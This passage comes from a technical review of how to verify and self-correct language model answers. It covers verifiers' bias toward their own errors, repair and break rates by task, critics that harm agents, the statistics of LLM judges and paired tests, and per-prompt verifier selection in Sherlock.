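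Jin and colleagues then had each model judge wrong answers from all six models, without telling it where they came from, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. After adjusting for how readily each verifier accepts answers and how convincing each generator's errors are, they found that every verifier was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, depending on the model. At those odds, a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78 to 93% of its own.

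This is stronger evidence that self-checking has a disadvantage of its own than Lu and colleagues' comparison, although it covers only small models and medical images. Models' general preference for their own answers explains part of the effect. In a separate test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, models favoured their own answers whether they were correct or wrong. On average, the preference was 7 points stronger for wrong answers, but the difference was not statistically clear for any single model.

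When the models checked their wrong answers to the image questions by solving the questions again, without seeing the original answers, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. Hiding the first answer therefore didn't make the check independent.

Extra information helped only when it bore directly on the question. In a small test with 40 images, Jin and colleagues had the models judge statements about the position of a marked region, such as whether it lay to the left or right of centre. Without help, the models gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts. This rose to 57% when they were given the relevant coordinate (horizontal for left-or-right questions, vertical for up-or-down questions), and was 44% when they were given the other coordinate.

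They used this result to build MirageCheck, a method for verifying answers that the model has initially accepted. The model first answers the question again to produce a rival answer, then writes a neutral question about the visual difference between the two. A fresh call, which is not given either answer, answers that question from the image. A last call decides which answer the observation supports and is not told which one came first.

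The method reduced the false-accept rate to 39.5%, compared with 58.9% for the best alternative tested, and raised balanced accuracy from 57.8% to 61.2%. It took about nine model calls per answer on two of the datasets. On the hardest dataset, MedXpert-QA, its balanced accuracy was slightly lower than an ordinary check's.

Better verdicts led to few corrected answers. Over five rounds, the models answered, checked their answers and answered again with the verdict as feedback. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary self-checking and stayed about the same, at 41.3%, with MirageCheck.

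Even among image questions, results from one area may not hold in another. In a smaller comparison of five models, false-accept rates were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. Jin and colleagues sorted the medical questions into seven types, including counting, anatomy and diagnosis, and found that the models were not consistently reliable on any of them.

### Self-correction by task

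Self-correction depends on the task in a similar way, but the model must also find a better answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their own answers once, without tools or outside feedback. The tasks included SAT problems and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard test of expert knowledge. The table shows repair and break rates calculated from their results. The Gemini Pro row combines Gemini 3 Pro on SAT with Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.

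| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT repair rate | SAT break rate | HLE accuracy | HLE repair rate | HLE break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% to 65% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% to 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% to 94% | 74% | 0% | 11.0% to 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% to 93% | 68% | 1% | 13.5% to 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% to 83% | 58% | 1% | 16.5% to 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
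| Gemini Pro | 97% to 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2% to 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, the models repaired at least half of their wrong answers and broke almost none of the correct ones. On HLE, four of the five models broke more than half of their correct answers. Accuracy still rose, because there were few correct answers to break. Claude Haiku started at 11% accuracy, just below the break-even accuracy of about 14% implied by its repair and break rates. Many of its correct answers may have been guesses, which a second attempt would easily change. The four models' break rates are imprecise because each model started with only 19 to 33 correct answers.

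Stav and colleagues looked for the causes in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated each of 23 subtasks from 1 to 100 for how much reasoning it required and how easy its answers were to check. Their ratings agreed closely. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the five models for some of the subtasks.

| Subtask | Reasoning required | Ease of checking | Change from self-correction (points) |
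|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (logic grids) | 97 | 36 | +16.2 |
| Web of lies (who tells the truth) | 89 | 62 | +13.4 |
| Object counting | 34 | 70 | +10.1 |
| Word sorting | 46 | 74 | +7.9 |
| Dyck languages (matching brackets) | 66 | 83 | +3.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 90 | 32 | −2.1 |
| Sarcasm detection | 22 | 18 | −3.4 |
| Movie recommendation | 12 | 8 | −4.3 |

The change in accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with the reasoning required. Both figures are rough because there were only 23 subtasks, and the true correlation with ease of checking could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Each subtask had around 40 questions, so small gains and losses could be due to chance. Accuracy rose most on zebra puzzles, although they were rated fairly low for ease of checking, which suggests that a second chance to reason can help even when checking isn't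 easy.

Stav and colleagues tested whether the ratings merely reflected initial accuracy, since models have more room to improve on subtasks where they start low. They found almost no correlation between initial accuracy and the change from self-correction (0.05). Initial accuracy was also only weakly correlated with ease of checking (0.13) and somewhat more strongly with the reasoning required (−0.32). A simple relation between initial accuracy and the change from self-correction is therefore unlikely, but gains could still be largest at middling accuracy, because a rank correlation can miss a relation that rises and then falls.

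The gains may also have other causes. The SAT revision prompt included an instruction to check every clause, which the original prompt lacked. Revision also used extra computation, and Stav and colleagues did not compare it with new attempts that used the same amount. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) points out that a revision can also score better only because a program can extract the final answer from its text more easily. Its method separates these formatting gains from gains in content.

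Some tasks have no single correct answer that a revision could undo. Stav and colleagues also tested Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a clue that should lead another to certain words. Claude Haiku changed its clue in 98.7% of turns and its score fell. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score rose even though it changed its clue in 85.0% of turns, so frequent revision isn't harmful in itself.

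### Stronger models in 2026

Newer and stronger models still show large differences between tasks, but the evidence that a different model makes a better checker is less clear. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether it does on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, with 150 planted errors. The reviewer was either Opus in a new session or a model from another developer.

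GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than Opus at finding the errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better than Opus. However, the models found partly different errors. One review by Opus and one by another model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from using GPT-5.4 rather than from combining models.

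Planted errors may also hide the main weakness of self-checking. Jin and colleagues found that models overlook their own mistakes, but the errors in Song's test were added deliberately. The lack of a clear difference between reviewers in Song's test therefore doesn't contradict what Jin and colleagues found.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also supports using other models. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote several answers to each question, and on all seven benchmarks, choosing among them by the agreement of models from other families was more accurate than letting DeepSeek judge its own answers. Agreement was also informative with a panel of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. But the DeepSeek test compares several judges with one, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from independence.

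Self-correction remains uneven among the newest models. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when an error in a simulation would overturn a research recommendation. After reviewing its choices, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 but introduced 15, a net gain of two. In Stav and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro gained only 1.4 points on the open-ended part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard and 1.1 on the multiple-choice part, although it started above 80% and had less room to improve. Its gains had no clear relation to ease of checking (correlation 0.13).

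Larger verifiers may still help on some hard material, despite the plateau that Zhou and colleagues found. They say the plateau arose because even their best models solved at most about 60% of the hard problems. Naik and colleagues found that leading commercial models accepted fewer flawed mathematical proofs than smaller open ones, and that more reasoning made every model's verdicts more consistent.

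The same judge can also be strict on one task and lenient on another. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding tasks because it treated optional conditions as requirements, but it was more lenient on research reports and often accepted partial reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding tasks but strict about facts and formatting in reports. A developer who relied on either judge's behaviour on coding tasks would be misled about how it handles reports.

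## Measuring a verification method task by task

Suppose a developer tests a check on four types of task, with the same number of questions for each. Accuracy rises by 12 points on the first type and 4 on the second, and falls by 2 on the third and 6 on the fourth. The average effect is a gain of 2 points. But if the first two types each make up 10% of what users ask, and the other two 40% each, the effect in use is

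0.1 × 12 + 0.1 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.6 points.

Users get worse answers even though the benchmark average went up. If the two question types in each pair are equally common, the check helps overall only when the first pair makes up more than a third of all questions.

Average accuracy can hide opposite changes on different kinds of cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a much more detailed prompt changed the judges' overall accuracy from 96.6% to 96.0%. Their accuracy rose by 4.5 points on ambiguous cases, to 66.3%, and fell by 4.5 points on a set of nearly clear-cut cases, to 93.6%. The average barely moved because the judges made no errors on the remaining cases, which were the large majority. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that more reasoning effort changed each judge's overall accuracy by at most 0.5 points, but a system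 that passed some cases from one judge to another became less accurate on five of nine datasets and more accurate on three.

Unless someone chooses the weights, larger benchmarks count for more in an average across benchmarks. Vasudev and colleagues tested their failure-predicting critic with the agent model Qwen-3-8B on three benchmarks. In the version that undid the agent's last action, the success rate fell by 3.7 points on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles, and by 4.4 points on 30 general-assistant tasks. It rose by 2.1 points on 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld. The average effect is −2.0 points if each benchmark counts equally, but only −0.2 points if each task counts equally.

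### Accurate verdicts and worse answers

Testing the verdicts alone takes fewer resources than testing the whole system, but accurate verdicts don't guarantee better answers. With Qwen, the critic in that experiment ranked failing runs as riskier than successful ones 98% of the time. Yet in one run on the 100 HotpotQA questions, acting on its alarms corrected 7 wrong answers and made 11 correct answers wrong.

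The ranking score comes from recorded runs, so it doesn't measure what an agent does after an alarm. In one run, the agent had to name the star of the television series *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. It had the answer at once, but an alarm led it to search, the search set off more alarms, and it ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotpotQA questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

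Most of the harm came from the interruptions themselves. Qwen succeeded on 57% of the questions without alarms, 51% with the critic's alarms, and 49% with random alarms at the same frequency. Even a perfect critic, which interrupted only runs that would otherwise fail, would have raised success by just 4 to 8 percentage points across the three models.

On ALFWorld, Qwen failed so often that interruptions had few successes to turn into failures. In a 50-task pilot, where it succeeded 10.7% of the time, interruptions repaired about 12% of failures and spoiled about 56% of successes. Those rates give a break-even accuracy of 18%, which is above Qwen's success rate, so the check should help. It did, but the gain from undoing actions fell from 4.7 points in the pilot to between 1.1 and 2.1 points on the full set. The 56% estimate was very uncertain because each pilot run contained only about five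 successes.

A critic can also harm a system by steering a search. Automated machine learning systems try many ways of building a predictive model from a table of data and keep the one that scores best on validation data. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, trained and scored 96 candidate models for each dataset in advance. They then compared four ways of choosing eight candidates to try:

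- a random search, with no critic
- a second random search with a different seed
- a language model that read the results so far, assessed them and named the next candidate
- an ideal search that always chose the best remaining candidate on the validation data

The score was AUC, the chance that the finished model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, AUC was lower than with random search on 7 of 8 datasets (p = 0.008 across all 8). The table shows the change in AUC relative to random search for four critics on six of the datasets.

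| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −0.245 | +0.001 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| Electricity | −0.072 | +0.012 | −0.031 | +0.006 |
| JM1 | −0.080 | −0.002 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| KC1 | −0.028 | −0.001 | −0.023 | 0.000 |
| Bank marketing | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| Credit-G | +0.006 | −0.012 | +0.006 | −0.001 |
| Average | −0.071 | 0.000 | −0.013 | +0.002 |

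Ministral-14B's average change is zero because a gain on one dataset cancels an equal loss on another, although changes this small could be chance. Llama-3.1-8B's average loss of 0.071 is close to its result on only two of the six datasets, Electricity and JM1. Du and colleagues chose the six datasets partly because of how Llama-3.1-8B had done on them, so the table probably overstates the advantage of stronger critics over it.

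The search always keeps the best candidate found so far, so a random mistake by the critic only uses up a round, much as random search would. When Du and colleagues replaced every choice of a good search method with a random one, the final AUC fell by less than 0.005. The critic's error rate therefore doesn't explain the harm. Repeatedly steering the search towards poor candidates does more damage. In one search, the critic correctly judged a model found in the first round to be strong and repeated that judgment in every later round, but wasted those rounds by proposing worse alternatives.

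They describe this with a simple model. Suppose that in a share q of rounds the critic finds the best of m random candidates, in a share β it picks one that cannot improve the result, and otherwise it chooses at random. An average round is then worth

1 + q(m − 1) − β

random draws, so the critic can beat random search only if q(m − 1) exceeds β. Meeting this condition isn't enough. If half the candidates are good, q = 0.3, m = 3 and β = 0.3, each round is worth 1.3 random draws on average. But it finds a good candidate with probability 0.3 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.46, compared with 0.5 for a random choice.

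This audit measures the critic within one system, where a single model call both assessed the results and chose the next candidate. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the criticism from the effect of the choice. The same 8-billion-parameter critic had almost no effect, or a slightly positive one, in five other settings, including forecasting and document retrieval.

High agreement with reference scores can also be misleading. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. The overall correlation was higher because all four responses to some prompts were poor, and both sets of scores reflected this. Such differences between prompts don't help a system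 choose between responses to the same one. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest gained only 21% of what a perfect choice would have gained over a random one.

GPT-5 often gave several responses the same score. It achieved 61% of the possible gain when it compared two responses directly, but 21% when it scored the same pairs separately. Testing the scores alone would have missed much of its ability as a verifier.

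### Questions and reference answers

To measure how a verification method affects answers, a developer needs a sample of questions from each type of task, a correct answer to each question, and an estimate of how often users ask each type. Using the same number of questions for each type makes the types easier to compare, but sampling in proportion to use usually gives a more precise estimate of the overall effect.

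Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, measured how much the error of an accuracy estimate can depend on how the sample is divided among groups. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro questions by the model's stated confidence and estimated its overall accuracy from 200 checked answers, weighting each group by its share of all answers. The typical error was 4.6 points when they checked the same number of answers from each group, and 2.5 points when they checked numbers proportional to group size. Equal sampling did worse because some groups contained very few answers.

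Where correct answers are expensive to obtain, a developer may let a judge grade the results. The share of answers the judge accepts is not the system's accuracy, however. If A is the true accuracy, the judge accepts a share

a = τA + f(1 − A), so A = (a − f) / (τ − f).

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers (τ = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3). If a system is right 70% of the time, the judge accepts 72% of its answers. If a check raises the system's accuracy by 5 points, acceptance rises by only 3 points, because the judge shrinks every difference by a factor of τ − f. Correcting for this requires human labels to estimate τ and f, and errors in those estimates have a larger effect when τ − f is small.

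The rates τ and f can also change when the developer adds the check. If the verifier and the grader make the same mistakes, the wrong answers that pass the check are the ones the grader is most likely to accept. The developer then needs to estimate both rates again on the checked answers.

Choi and colleagues calculated when a judge reduces the number of human labels needed to estimate accuracy. Compared with checking a random sample by hand, the saving factor is

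A(1 − A)(τ − f)² / [A√(τ(1 − τ)) + (1 − A)√(f(1 − f))]².

With A = 0.7, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the formula gives 0.63, so using the judge requires about 60% more labels. With τ = 0.95 and f = 0.1, it gives 2.6, and the judge saves more than half the labels. The formula assumes unlimited judge calls and the best possible split of labels between correct and wrong answers.

Even under those assumptions, only 6 of 56 pairs of models saved any labels on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its saving factor was only 0.25. GPT-5.5 answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also warns against computing statistics directly from judges' raw scores, a practice it describes as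 common.

### Baselines and spending levels

The basic test compares results with and without the check, using the same generator, prompt and questions. If the check acts only on finished answers, the developer can apply it to the answers already collected, so every difference comes from the check. If the check interrupts an agent, the developer has to run the system again, and some answers will change by chance. In Vasudev and colleagues' experiment, GLM-4.7 without a critic succeeded on 74%, 71% and 66% of the same 100 questions in three runs. Repeating the unchecked run, as Du and colleagues did with their second random search, shows how much results vary by chance.

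Another baseline should cost the same but use no separate verifier. The money could go to more answers and a majority vote, for example, or to a stronger generator. A check that beats one cheap answer may still be a poor use of the money. In a small example from *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge chose among four candidate answers to each of 30 questions. The judge's choice was right on three questions, the first candidate on four and the majority vote on six. These differences could be due to chance, but the results give no reason to pay for the judge.

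*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) found that two simple methods, giving the judge a criterion suited to the task and combining several of its scores, produced nearly all the available gains. Showing the judge an example that had already been scored, or passing difficult cases to a stronger model, did not reliably do better at a similar cost.

Accuracy can rise and then fall as compute increases, so the developer needs results at several compute levels, including the one intended for use. The weak critic in Du and colleagues' audit lost 0.245 AUC on the Adult dataset with 96 candidates and 8 rounds, but matched random search with 250 candidates and 20 rounds. Both quantities changed, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. Using more compute for the critic itself did not reliably help. Step-by-step reasoning reduced its loss on Adult to 0.041, but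 taking five samples of that reasoning used five times as much compute and did worse.

A curve can also show a steady benefit. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judges chose the best of several answers to open-ended questions. The gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40. The average candidate stayed about as good as a single answer, so the gain came from the judges' choices. The language model GPT-OSS-120B graded the results, and one of the judges was GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family, so shared preferences may have inflated the gain.

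The best-scoring setting on a measured curve tends to look better than it is, because its lead is partly luck. Vasudev and colleagues tried six alarm thresholds on 100 questions and got success rates between 43% and 54%, with no smooth pattern. A developer who chooses the best-scoring setting should test it again on new questions.

### Fixed and broken answers

For each task type and spending level, the developer counts the wrong answers the check fixed and the correct answers it broke. Suppose the check fixed 30 of 500 answers and broke 18, for a net gain of 12 answers, or 2.4 percentage points. If 350 answers were correct at the start and 150 were wrong, the repair rate is 30/150, or 20%, and the break rate is 18/350, or about 5%.

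McNemar's test estimates how easily chance could produce such an imbalance. It ignores the 452 questions whose result didn't change and asks whether the other 48 split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would. The statistic is

(30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144 / 48 = 3.0,

which gives a p-value of about 0.08. If the check had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The usual cut-off is 5%, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

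This version of the test gives p-values that are slightly too low when counts are small. *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses a correction that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, which here lowers the statistic to 2.5 and raises p to about 0.11. An exact calculation that treats each changed result as a fair coin toss gives about the same p-value. *MRI-Eval* (2026) uses the exact calculation when fewer than 25 results change.

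The test result depends on both how many answers change and how one-sided the changes are. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates this with 8 answers fixed and 1 broken out of 20. The net gain is only 7 answers, but the exact p-value is 0.04.

The test can detect harm only if the experiment allows correct answers to become wrong. The set-up of *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024) made this impossible. Such an experiment can show that reflection repairs errors, but not the net effect of asking a system to reflect on all its answers.

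An interval is often more useful than a p-value. For the 500 answers, the 95% interval for the change is about −0.3 to +5.1 points. If the developer had kept only the two totals, 350 and 362 correct, the interval would be about twice as wide, from −3.2 to +8.0. Pairing the results by question removes the variation caused by some questions being easier than others, which is why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the differences for each question.

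Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared paired and unpaired calculations on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The unpaired calculation typically required 2.15 times as many questions. Results on questions about the same subject may also be correlated, and treating them as independent then makes the confidence interval too narrow. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small to measure reliably. The number rose to six when Kotawala accounted for correlation within subjects.

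These intervals treat the questions as a sample from a larger set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark itself from accuracy on similar questions in general. The second is more uncertain, but it's usually what a developer needs to know. Knowing where the variation comes from also helps a developer decide whether to add questions or repeat runs. In an example from NIST's summary of the report, a group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On questions about tables, results differed more between questions, so a developer would learn most from adding questions. On logical fallacies, results differed more when a model answered the same question again, so repeated runs would be more useful there than on tables.

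The counts also give the cost per net correction, which is the added cost divided by the number of fixed answers minus broken ones. If the check costs one cent per answer, checking 500 answers costs $5, or about 42 cents per net correction. Dividing by the 30 fixed answers alone would give 17 cents, but that ignores the answers the check broke. The interval for this cost has no upper limit because the data are compatible with a net gain of zero. In the *ProofCouncil* test, the full system cost more than $1,500 for each research problem it solved beyond the number solved by the single query.

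### Acceptance rates for each task

A developer also needs τ and f for each task type, because they help explain a gain or loss and predict the effect of other settings. Combining the answers from all tasks before calculating these rates can make a useless verifier look good.

Suppose a verifier checks 100 easy answers, of which 90 are correct, and 100 hard answers, of which 10 are correct. It accepts 90% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones, whether they are correct or not. It therefore accepts 83 of the 100 correct answers and 27 of the 100 wrong ones, so the combined rates are τ = 0.83 and f = 0.27. But for any one question, the verifier is no more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. If the system draws many candidates per question and submits an accepted one, its accuracy remains 50%, below the 61% predicted from the combined rates.

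Iyengar found an error of this kind in forecasts for GPQA. The table compares the gains given earlier for nine judge calls with two forecasts from a smaller labelled sample.

| Candidates per question | Actual gain (points) | Predicted from pooled judge rates | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.2 | +3.7 | +1.2 |
| 16 | +3.3 | +7.3 | +3.3 |
| 64 | +4.8 | +10.0 | +4.6 |

With 64 candidates, the pooled forecast was about twice the real gain. The judges' rates of accepting correct and wrong answers both varied with question difficulty (rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.65), and pooling removed this relation. The better forecast came from applying the formula to each question in the sample, using that question's candidates and verdicts, and then averaging the results.

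A forecast only has to rank the options correctly to be useful for choosing between them. Pooled rates predicted the right direction, but on the software issues in SWE-bench Verified they sometimes led to the wrong choice. With 16 attempts per issue, the threshold chosen using them was too strict. Across all numbers of attempts, the options chosen using pooled rates were on average 2.4 points less accurate than the best available, compared with 0.3 points when the forecast let the rates vary by issue.

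### The case for averages

The strongest reason to use an average is that most tests are too small to say much about each task. If the correctness of a share d of the answers changes and the true effect is δ, the number of questions needed is about

7.85 (d − δ²) / δ².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level. The table applies it to the four effects at the start of the section, assuming that 15% of results change on each task type.

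| True effect | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| +12 points | 75 |
| −6 points | 320 |
| +4 points | 730 |
| −2 points | 2,900 |

With 100 questions per type, a developer could expect to detect only the 12-point gain. Three of the four measured effects might easily have the wrong sign. The average of all four has a standard error of about 1.9 points, compared with 3.9 for each type, but even 1.9 is too large to establish a gain of 2 points.

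Averaging across question sets does not always reduce noise. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulated a comparison of two models on three question sets and found that one small set could account for most of the uncertainty in the average. The 95% interval for the difference in average accuracy ran from −5.9 to +1.0 points. Because this interval includes zero, the comparison did not detect a difference that had been built into the simulation.

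Partial pooling is a compromise between separate results and one average. It moves each task's measured effect towards the overall average, and moves it further when the measurement is noisy. In the simplest version, the estimate for a task is

average + w × (measured effect − average), with w = T² / (T² + s²),

where s is the standard error of the measured effect and T is the estimated spread of the true effects. With 100 questions per type, w is about 0.76 in the example, and the four effects become +9.6, +3.5, −1.0 and −4.0. Weighted by use, they average −0.7 points instead of −1.6. With only 25 questions per type, chance alone could explain almost all the differences, and every estimate would be close to +2.

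*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) found that analysing many datasets together in a hierarchical model gave estimates with less error than averaging each dataset's results separately. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed HiBayES, software for similar analyses of AI tests with several levels, such as questions within subjects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted models with and without partial pooling across five laboratory tasks and used cross-validation to choose between them.

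The method assumes that the tasks are similar enough to provide information about one another. If a check is harmful on one unusual task, partial pooling will understate the harm, so a report should also include the unadjusted counts. Four task types are too few to estimate T reliably.

Another problem is that testing many task types separately makes false positives more likely. If a check has no effect on any of 20 task types, the chance that at least one result passes the 5% cut-off is 64%, assuming independent tests. *MRI-Eval* corrects for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of categories, nine. The Holm procedure, which *LLMAdBench* uses, is less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result that misses the cut-off. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a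 Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models on questions from 14 subjects and found that claims about their ranking held up only when the analysis both paired the models' results by question and corrected for the number of comparisons.

Such corrections can change a conclusion. Vasudev and colleagues' critic had its best result with Qwen on ALFWorld, a gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.014). They tested four versions of the intervention there, and if that p-value is uncorrected, accounting for all four raises it to 0.056. They also estimated that the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points, and they treat the gain as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size. MiniMax's losses on HotpotQA are far too large for these objections to matter.

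Preregistration limits the number of comparisons. Before running the check, the developer writes down a few task groups, their weights, the spending levels and the main outcome measure, such as the effect weighted by use. Groups chosen afterwards can produce a pattern from noise. The developer also can't form groups from the results of the same run, since accuracy can't fall on questions that the unchecked system got wrong. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* followed part of this procedure. It developed its selection rule on 120 questions, fixed the rule, and then tested it once on 30 others.

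A developer also needs an average if the check must be either on or off for everyone. That average should weight each task type by its share of real use, so it still requires an estimate for each type. With those estimates, the developer can update the result when use changes, or give more weight to tasks on which a wrong answer does more harm. The estimates can also show whether it would be better to check only some task types. If the effects in the example are real and the system can recognise the task type, checking only the first two types would turn the loss of 1.6 points into a gain of 1.6.

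## Deciding when and how much to check

Even with good estimates for each type of task, a developer still has to decide which check to use on a given answer, if any, and how much to spend on it. One way is to give every option a utility,

utility = accuracy gain − λ × cost,

and choose the option with the highest. The number λ sets how many points of accuracy each extra unit of cost must bring. Skipping the check gains nothing and costs nothing, so its utility is zero, and a check is worthwhile only if its utility is positive.

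In a made-up example, self-consistency costs 4 times as much as an unchecked answer, and a strong critic costs 12 times as much. On coding tasks, self-consistency raises accuracy by 6 points and the critic raises it by 10. On factual questions, self-consistency raises it by 2 points and the critic by 1. The table shows the utilities at three values of λ.

| λ | Coding, self-consistency | Coding, critic | Facts, self-consistency | Facts, critic | Best choice |
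|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 7 | 1 | −2 | Critic for coding, self-consistency for facts |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −11 | Self-consistency for coding, no check for facts |
| 2 | −2 | −14 | −6 | −23 | No check for either |

A developer with a fixed budget can raise λ until the average cost fits it. If the two types of question are equally common, the choices at λ = 0.25 cost 8 units on average and gain 6 points. Using the critic on every question would cost 12 units and gain only 5.5 points. In Sherlock, Ro and colleagues use this formula and describe λ as the system's willingness to pay, but a higher λ makes the system spend less.

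### Choosing a verifier for each prompt

The best verifier can differ even between similar tasks, so Sherlock selects one for each prompt. To train the selector, Ro and colleagues ran every verifier on prompts from a range of benchmarks and recorded its cost and how much it changed accuracy. A small language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, and a few further layers turn these into a probability for each verifier.

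Training compares each verifier's utility with the average for all verifiers on the same prompt. If three verifiers have utilities of 5, 2 and −1, the average is 2, so training makes the selector more likely to choose the first and less likely to choose the third. In use, the system runs the verifier with the highest probability. A single prompt provides little information because a verifier either repairs the answer, breaks it or leaves its correctness unchanged, so the selector has to learn from many similar prompts.

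Ro and colleagues compared the selector with three alternatives. The first used the same verifier for every prompt. The second sorted prompts into instruction-following, coding, mathematics and tool use, and used the best verifier for each category. The third was an oracle that used the correct answer to find the cheapest verifier that produced it.

The selector was more accurate than the fixed choices at the same cost and came close to the oracle. On three workflow benchmarks, it was also more accurate than the per-category choice and cost less. The program that sorted the prompts into four categories made few mistakes, so the per-category choice probably did worse because the categories were too coarse. No real selector could match the oracle, which is scored as correct even when a verifier is right only by chance.

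To use Sherlock in a new domain, a developer needs example workflows with the output of every step and the correct final answers. New workflows in the same domain need no further labels. The selector isn't updated during use, so if the prompts change, it keeps choosing verifiers the same way until someone retrains it. The reported costs include the verifiers but not the selector or the runs that produced its training data. The selector is small, but running every verifier on every training prompt may be expensive.

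### Choosing which steps to check

Sherlock also selects which steps of a workflow to check. To find where errors do the most damage, Ro and colleagues ran more than 100 workflows normally, then introduced a fault into one step at a time and reran the later steps. They created each fault by changing the step's instructions, removing some of its context or replacing its output with a wrong one.

Faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the second most, and faults in the middle steps did the least. Steps that combined many inputs were more vulnerable, but the number of later steps that used a step's output made little difference. Sherlock therefore checks the last step first, then the first step, then the middle steps in order of how many inputs they combine, until the budget runs out. With the same budget and selector,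 this order gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks.

The experiment measured how much harm an error in each step does, but not how often each step goes wrong. Suppose one step fails 1% of the time and spoils the final answer in 90% of those cases, while another fails 20% of the time and spoils it in 30%. The second step causes more than six times as many wrong answers, so it may be the better place for a check. Ro and colleagues also derived the order partly from two of the three benchmarks they used to test the whole system, so the order may work less well on other benchmarks.

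The whole system was 18.3% more accurate on average than the same workflows without checks. It spent 26.0% less on verification than AFlow, a method that searches for a good workflow by trial and error.

To save time, Sherlock starts the later steps while a check is still running and repeats them if the check changes the output. This shortened the average time to a checked result by 22% to 49%, depending on the benchmark, but it can waste computation. If a check changes 20% of outputs and the later steps run during each check cost 10 cents, the expected waste is 2 cents per check. On instruction-following and tool tasks, Sherlock keeps the later results if the revised text is similar enough to the original. On code and mathematics, text similarity did not reliably show whether two answers were equivalent, so Sherlock repeats the later steps after any change.

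### Dividing compute between solving and checking

A system that generates several candidate answers has to divide its compute between writing more candidates and checking each one more times. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with a verifier that reasons about each solution before giving a verdict. The verifier method averaged several verdicts per solution and chose the solution with the highest average.

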